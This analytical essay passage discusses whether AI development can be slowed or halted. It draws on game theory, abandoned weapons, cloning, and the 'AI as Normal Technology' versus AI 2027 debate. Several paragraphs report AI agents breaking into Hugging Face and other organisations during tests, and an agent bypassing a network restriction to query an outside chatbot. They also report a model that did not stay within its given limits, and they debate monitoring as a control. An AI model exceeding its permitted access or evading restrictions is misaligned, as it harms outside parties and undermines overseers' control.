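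Grace says she made the numbers up. She also reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, a level at which the players in this game would race. But human extinction is surely worse than losing to a rival. If the disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a chance of about 8%, so even fairly optimistic players could have reason to hold back together.

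The 90% figure does not depend on the size of the disaster. If the rival is building anyway, holding back does not prevent the disaster, and it adds the risk of losing to the rival. Fear can therefore make a joint halt attractive without giving either side a reason to stop alone. For a joint halt, each side would need to see what the other was doing. The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful if racing makes both sides careless.

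In a more elaborate model, Grace lets players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and AI built without enough safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other player still does best by working entirely on safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace concluded only that the case for racing is far from obvious, and she was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise.

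### The abandoned projects

Matthijs Maas, who collected examples of unusual technical paths in older societies, has also collected cases of restraint. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weapons that governments planned or began to develop and then gave up. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. In another case, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

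Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember new weapons better than cancelled ones. Those who do remember a cancelled project tend to assume it would never have worked, so they don't count cancelling it as a choice.

That warning is fair, but it also shows how hard the cases are to classify. Maas includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, the American AI programme of the 1980s, because the government moved its money from machines that think to more practical computing. The AI Now Institute, however, counts the programme as a failure. If officials stopped because the machines did not work, they were not holding back a working technology. Maas listed about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more study. Even a perfect list would not show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a matching list of failed attempts.

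Maas does not expect restraining AI development to be easy. He thinks past projects were easier to stop when they needed many years of work before producing anything useful, when one institution controlled them, or when the public found them repellent. AI companies can sell each intermediate model, several of them compete, and hundreds of millions of people use their products.

### Forgetting how to build a bomb

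Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. Governments abandoned most of these, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. This makes nuclear weapons a fairly good example of states limiting the *spread* of a decisive technology, but a poor one of states preventing its arrival, because the United States built and used the bomb within a few years of starting.

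MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an important though qualified sense, if weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors. They argued that design depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Without that skill, a later government would have to reinvent the weapons rather than follow written instructions. This challenges the common assumption that knowledge of how to make a weapon is permanent once somebody has invented it.

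The history of the atomic bomb supports them better than one might expect. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because its work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet physicists were excellent, had top priority from Stalin and set out simply to copy it, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb.

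Part of the Soviet delay came from making plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the comparison does not measure tacit knowledge alone. Other evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier. Nautilus recounts an American experiment of the 1960s in which three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons successfully designed a bomb on paper from unclassified sources, though they did not have to produce the plutonium or machine the parts. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

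AI resembles the bomb in some of these respects. Training a leading model takes a lot of specialized equipment and experienced teams, and much of what those teams know about why a training run goes wrong is probably tacit. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, many kinds of specialists, and somewhere to build and test. For advanced AI, the list would include chips and power stations instead of uranium, and a government could control either.

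The similarity to nuclear weapons ends once an AI model exists. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, whereas Fuchs's sketch only described a bomb. With enough chips they can run the model, even if they could not have trained it. AI would also be harder to inspect. American intelligence could follow South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail, but an observer who finds a data centre cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. And if AI comes to do most AI research, the skill of designing AI will no longer disappear when a generation of engineers retires.

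### Why is there no human clone?

In about 2002 the lawyer and bioethicist Alexander Capron made a forecast that sounds much like forecasts about AI. He argued in *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning* that if any laboratory was free to clone human embryos for research, someone would clone babies or at least seriously try to. He therefore wanted an international moratorium on all human cloning.

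Laboratories did clone human embryos, beginning in 2013, and other groups soon repeated the work. In January 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, expected the arguments for human cloning to return, because they had faded partly because nobody could clone a primate. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, wrote that as far as he knew no one had made a cloned baby, tried to make one, or announced a plan to. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* found the same almost 30 years after Dolly. A secret attempt is possible, but Capron's prediction appears to have failed.

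Law explains some of this restraint. Futurism cites a count of 46 countries that ban all human cloning and 32 more that ban it only for reproduction. Greely pointed out that many other countries had never banned it, and that the laws had hardly changed since several people were publicly promising to clone humans. He considered the restraint "a real mystery".

Part of the explanation is that few people want a clone. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge: "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* adds that polls have shown overwhelming opposition and that cloning children is not part of any respectable research agenda. The harm to people would also be obvious. Producing the two cloned monkeys took 417 eggs and 63 surrogate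 mothers, and only six pregnancies resulted.

Researchers had one strong reason to clone embryos, which was to get stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. From 2006 they learned to make such cells from ordinary skin, without eggs or embryos. Because this simpler method did the same job, it cast doubt on the value of cloning and made abstaining easier. Grace hopes for a similar substitute in AI. She suggests that narrow systems for medicine might deliver much of what people want from AI without anyone building a general agent.

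The cloning case shows that countries can converge on restraint without a universal treaty and that a confident forecast about what scientists will do can be wrong, but not that countries would refuse something they badly wanted. Barnett and colleagues' explanation is plausible: the benefits of cloning are too distant, whereas AI companies earn money within months of training a model.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

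Forecasts often leave out people who fight back, which is Jedlička's main complaint. He directs it chiefly at two scenarios from 2025 in which people lose control gradually, without an intelligence explosion. In one, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over work, culture and administration piece by piece until institutions stop serving human interests. In the other, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until society collapses.

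Both scenarios contain feedback, but Jedlička objects that all of it makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken institutions, which then fail to prevent more job losses. He wants scenarios to include feedback that slows the process as well. People may reinterpret what is happening to them, organise, strike, sabotage machines or elect different governments. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers for rules on the use of AI.

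From this he derives the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that comes from *expecting* a technological singularity. It occurs when responses to the expected machine grow strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. It could come years before the machine and could prevent it from ever existing, which would make the forecast self-defeating in Merton's sense.

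The criticism is strongest against scenarios in which people have decades to notice what is happening to them and do nothing. But Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, and by Jedlička's own account they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. That is a serious answer, because strikes and mutinies work when rulers need workers and soldiers. If AI removed that need, later resistance would have much less effect. The disagreement is then about whether people will organise before they lose the power to disrupt anything, and neither side can settle this by listing past revolts. Jedlička acknowledges that the English machine-breakers had little lasting effect and says today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

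His critique also applies to an intelligence explosion. But if the explosion took only months and happened inside a single company, there would be little time for a mass movement once it had begun. Effective resistance would have to start in anticipation, which Jedlička's concept allows for.

The concept of a social singularity is too broad to favour restraint, though. Jedlička says that society in a social singularity acts as if the threshold were already under way "or treats its arrival as inevitable". A government that invested heavily in AI for fear of losing a race would fit this description as well as one that banned it. He accepts that a revolt might fail and strengthen the existing order, and that nobody can predict when such a break will come. Without a stated threshold, a prediction of a social singularity would be hard to disprove, even if one would be easy to recognise in hindsight.

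### Changing the form rather than the pace

A society may want to change what kind of AI is developed rather than slow its development. Grace argues that slowing a field takes little understanding, because clumsy rules delay things every day. Speeding up one particular kind of technology is harder, since the people in charge have to know what they want.

Early choices can make a large difference. MacKenzie takes from the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David the idea that a technology improves as more people adopt it, because users gain experience and attract further research. A design may therefore become the best because it took an early lead. Railways are a simpler case of lock-in, in which political events affected the width of track but not whether railways were built. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over track width with an Act in 1846, and Jedlička notes that the Union's victory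 in the Civil War helped one width displace more than twenty others in the United States.

He finds the same kind of influence in AI. China has binding rules on what generative AI may produce, and tests suggest that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions as a result. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use, while others sell access and keep the weights private. These differences in what the technology is like and who controls it count against the claim that AI can take only one form. They have little bearing on whether AI systems will learn to design better ones, since a model that avoids political questions can still do AI research.

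### What the companies stopped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their own work. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, stayed on hold until 28 August. After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

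OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

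So a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, even with competitors close behind. This counts against the strongest reading of Vinge, on which rivals would press ahead whatever they feared. It is weak evidence that a company would give up superhuman AI. An AI that attacks strangers' computers is a bad product, so pausing work on it protects the business, just as recalling cars with faulty brakes does. The companies also chose what to pause, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what stopped. The August pause ended quickly. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

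### Would rivals stop together?

The companies' statements about one another are less encouraging than their own pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in Grace's game would reason the same way if its rival were already building. Six months later Anthropic did pause some training, which suggests that the policy rules out pauses that would set the company back badly but leaves room for less damaging ones.

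Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for joint action in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

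Rival chief executives rarely agree, but the step that two of them adopted does not by itself slow any company down. OpenAI's September pause did not become a shared one either. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, which shows that it was not holding back products to match OpenAI's pause. The announcement is little evidence of what Google was training that week, because companies finish training a model well before they announce it.

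Governments could bind all the companies at once, the approach that follows from Dafoe's theory of competition. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. After a summit with Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on the subject, but none of these measures limits AI training.

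These measures may still matter for a later agreement. In Grace's game, players who would both prefer a joint halt fail to reach it when neither can see what the other is doing. Evaluators inside a company, or auditors with real access, could supply some of that information. The incident channel is less useful for this because each government decides what to report.

### How long could a halt last?

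The pauses of known length lasted weeks. OpenAI's September pause had lasted less than three weeks by early October, so it is too early to tell from it whether a company will keep to a pause once its rivals release better products.

The pauses also differed in kind from a lasting halt. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on the idea of tacit knowledge and treats a nuclear arsenal as a large sociotechnical system. To make disarmament hard to reverse, a country would have to dismantle that system, including its materials, skills and institutions, and the meaning that people attach to the weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its staff, chips and models, and intended to resume. A company that keeps buying chips during a pause may even make up part of the lost time afterwards.

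Some proponents think that any halt would eventually fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, argued that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. In his view, if all the large companies held back, they would only postpone that date, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. This is close to Bostrom's argument that neglected technologies become cheap.

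Grace replies that people are too quick to treat a temporary delay as no delay. In an extra year, researchers could make AI safer, relations between governments could improve, and the public could change its mind, as it did about the new coronavirus in February 2020. She also doubts that a year or two is the most anyone could gain, because regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect the pressure to end a halt to grow over time. How long people could resist that pressure depends largely on whether they could also stop chips and algorithms from improving, which none of the pauses of 2026 tried to do.

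## Is forecasting AI as a normal technology less deterministic?

Forecasting AI as a normal technology is less deterministic about AI's effects on society, because it assumes they depend mostly on the people and organisations that use it. But its timing is based on a historical pattern in which important technologies take decades to spread, and that pattern may not continue, just as an exponential trend may not.

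In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, and they expect its capabilities to keep growing. Unlike Katja Grace, they see little need to slow research down, because they think society limits how fast any new capability takes effect. They explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

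### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, customs and laws to change. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

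Safety is one reason for delay. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

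Habit and organisation also cause delay. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody could plan these changes fully in advance, so firms had to experiment.

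Developing a product can be slow too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on the roads.

This account includes much of what STS critics found missing from other forecasts. In it, doctors, factory owners and regulators set the pace, while in Kurzweil's equations people appear only as a sum of money that grows with time. But Narayanan and Kapoor put nearly all the human choice at the end of the process. They take rising capability more or less as given, and have written that capability progress is easier to predict than AI's social effects. A constructivist would object that people also decide which capabilities to develop.

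The essay says little about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

### The reply from the forecasters

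*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow diffusion. It argues that they looked at cautious users, such as hospitals, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

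Narayanan and Kapoor answered that "deployment is not diffusion". Most American doctors told a medical association that they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since the forecasters count people who have tried AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much of those people's work depends on it.

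The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. An intelligence explosion needs only the laboratories to use AI for their own research, and they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. Slow adoption by a cautious hospital would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. But on Dafoe's theory, military competition is the kind that states find hardest to escape.

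The second dispute is about limits on the speed of research. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It suggests that driverless cars may have taken two decades because of how much data AI needed at the time, and that this need could fall. This is a fair reply, although a teenager has also had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. It works less well where the data do not exist yet, since a five-year drug trial takes five years however quickly AI learns from the results. Both sides expect AI to take over AI research gradually, but the AI Futures Project replies that the face of Mount Everest is also gradual and continuous, yet dangerously steep. The pace would depend on the returns parameter *r*, and neither essay argues in detail for a particular value.

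Third, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" means much. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power through tools. AI would therefore have to beat people who use AI, and they see few real tasks where it could do so by a wide margin. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied by citing a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which uses similar arguments to argue that no machine can be larger than a human being. It added that the best human forecasters keep getting better, so there is no reason to treat the current record as the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters have improved and credit better tools and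 training. But comparing AI with people who use AI assumes that the person still contributes something. In chess, as they acknowledge, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If AI research became like chess, people using AI would do little better than AI alone.

The fourth disagreement is about how to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access, more than on giving AI the right values. The AI Futures Project thinks this will work only while AI is close to human ability, and compares it to using ordinary password advice against a national spy agency. The break-in at Hugging Face gives both sides some support. OpenAI says ordinary monitoring would have helped, but the company had not been using it on those tests, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's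 expectation that organisations will be careful.

The last two disagreements are about what to do under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative" because its true probability might be zero, and they distinguish it from risks like nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that in early 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative. It also argues that a danger 50 years away is worth preparing for now, just as it would have been worth preparing for antibiotic resistance that far ahead. Neither reply depends on how fast AI will spread.

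### Agreement about the next few years

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It describes a two-day workshop that July where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Their agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". They define it as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. Both agree that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

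They also agreed on some predictions that people can check:

- By 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
- At the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year the world would still look much as it did in 2025.

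The *AI 2027* team agreed to the last prediction "only barely". Its three signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Seven months earlier, when they published the scenario, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. These shifts of two to four years suggest that they did not treat the timetable as fixed.

The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it inside a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long use in the world, which would slow its development. The other side expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI does all the research at an AI company. But both sides said that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Watching for one would make little sense if nobody could do anything about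 it.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on the ethics of future technology, shows that someone can reject determinism without expecting slow diffusion. It describes much of the theory of existential risk from AI as explicitly deterministic, because some of the theorists claim to know that superintelligent AI will kill everyone whatever kind of society receives it. But it argues that companies can deliver a new AI model to billions of people through a software update. It says that around 2010, research on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this deployment, but the change affected Facebook's users without requiring them to learn anything new.

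### A ceiling that moved

Sceptics can also treat a pattern in history as a law. Theodore Modis, who criticised Kurzweil's exponentials, preferred the S-curve, and Fisher and Severini report his claim to have fitted more of them than anyone in history. The usual formula gives the share of people using something at time *t*:

*f*(*t*) = *M* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *k* sets how quickly the share rises, and *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. The curve looks exponential while the share is well below the ceiling. In Modis's 2005 forecast of internet use, *M* was about 72%, some 20 points below the level Americans have since reached.

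An S-curve suits a percentage, which cannot pass 100, but nothing in the formula explains why internet use should stop at 72%. Modis often compared such growth to an animal population filling its habitat. But the internet's habitat grew as people did more of their banking, shopping and talking online and began to carry the internet on their phones. Fisher and Severini object that such a model "assumes what it tries to explain". Modis had called his figure notional, so his forecast shows how S-curves go wrong more than it shows overconfidence.

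The same problem arises with AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, report Census figures on the share of American firms that use AI. That share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, based on the same survey question. The table shows three ways to extend these two figures, each of which fits them exactly.

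| | S-curve with 40% ceiling | Straight line | S-curve with 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| July 2029 | 35% | 40% | 47% |
| July 2031 | 38% | 52% | 65% |

After one more year, the two forecasts would be hard to distinguish in a survey. After five years, they would differ on whether most firms use AI or only a minority do. More data would narrow the range, but Modis had several years of data and still set the ceiling too low.

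### Is slow diffusion a law?

Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as though slow diffusion were inevitable. They say that institutions "inherently" limit its speed, and that because electricity, computers and the internet took decades, "we should expect the same to happen with AI". Three well-known cases are a small sample. Penicillin took only a few years once wartime governments wanted it, although a drug doesn't require anyone to rebuild a factory around it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's early effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

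Their argument is still better than a fitted curve because it gives causes. A researcher can find out whether a hospital is waiting for a regulator, a test result or a change in its doctors' habits, and a government that wants faster adoption can work on that cause. The claim that diffusion is slow is a generalisation about sociotechnical systems, much like Hughes's account of momentum, and people can change the conditions that slow it.

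But the causes Kapoor and Narayanan give do not support all of their dates. In the joint statement, they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The reasons hospitals adopt software slowly today are weak evidence about the 2070s, when the hospitals, the laws and the software will all have changed. For a forecast that long, they are relying on the historical pattern itself, as Modis did.

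They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, writing that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people rapidly. This makes their view less deterministic, because a prescription assumes that people can choose. It also makes the forecast less dependable, since an AI company or an army may ignore the advice. They say that human choices could even lead to a future like *AI 2027*.

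The normal-technology view can also be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as "almost tautological" and say that a capability breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This is consistent, because their forecast is about AI's effects, but it means that benchmark results have almost no bearing on whether they are right. Their concession that strong AGI within a decade would count against them is therefore valuable.

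### The record so far

The forecasters have done better on capability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. They assessed their own predictions, and accuracy varied widely between them, but the overall pace of a scenario that many readers found far-fetched was off by less than a factor of two.

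More cautious forecasters have tended to expect too little. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, and the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one with OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context. The joint statement had listed this test among those AI might master by 2027 or 2028.

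The joint statement may have been too cautious in predicting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others may contain errors, and mathematics, unlike many sciences, doesn't require laboratory experiments. But if even a modest share of the results are correct and new, both sides underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries independently.

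*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) also challenges the prediction about persuasion. It found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This does not refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor limited it to persuading people to act against their own interests and noted that people often give to charity willingly. But it does count against their broader expectation that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

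Diffusion has been much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. At the start of 2025, Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* forecast rapid change in some sectors and much slower adoption across the economy. The rise in adoption from 18% to 22% of American firms fits that forecast well. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One would expect this if writing code was never the slowest part of getting software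 to people who want it.

Kokotajlo's earlier record shows the same split. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" "eerily accurate", but say he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong and has conceded this.

Capability and diffusion figures support different sides because they measure different parts of the process. A benchmark records what a model can do on a set problem, often with expert help and no customer waiting. A census counts firms, so it gives the same weight to a shop that uses a chatbot occasionally as to a bank that has reorganised around AI, and it leaves out what happens inside OpenAI. Each side can also accept the other's best figures. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for fast progress on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* agreed that diffusion would be gradual before strong AGI. The figures are therefore stronger evidence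 against the views that AI would stall, or that it would have transformed ordinary businesses by now, than against either side in this exchange.

### Being right for different reasons

A forecast's accuracy over two years does not settle whether it is deterministic, because a determinist and a non-determinist can make the same forecast. One person might have expected better models in 2026 because they believed technology follows its own course, and another because several companies had the money and motive to build them and nobody seemed likely to stop them. Better models arrived, so both predictions were correct. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what would have happened if people had decided differently, which people can rarely observe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses are a small exception, but they were too short and partial to show much.

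Either forecast may also have been performative, meaning that it helped bring about what it predicted. Investors who read *AI 2027* may have bought more chips, and executives who read that adoption takes decades may have decided to wait.

A forecast can also fail even if its author is not a determinist. If governments had halted the training of new models at the start of 2026, *AI 2027* would have scored far below 65%, whatever its authors believed about human choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion would have looked excellent, even though the halt would have had nothing to do with how hospitals work or how factories are laid out.
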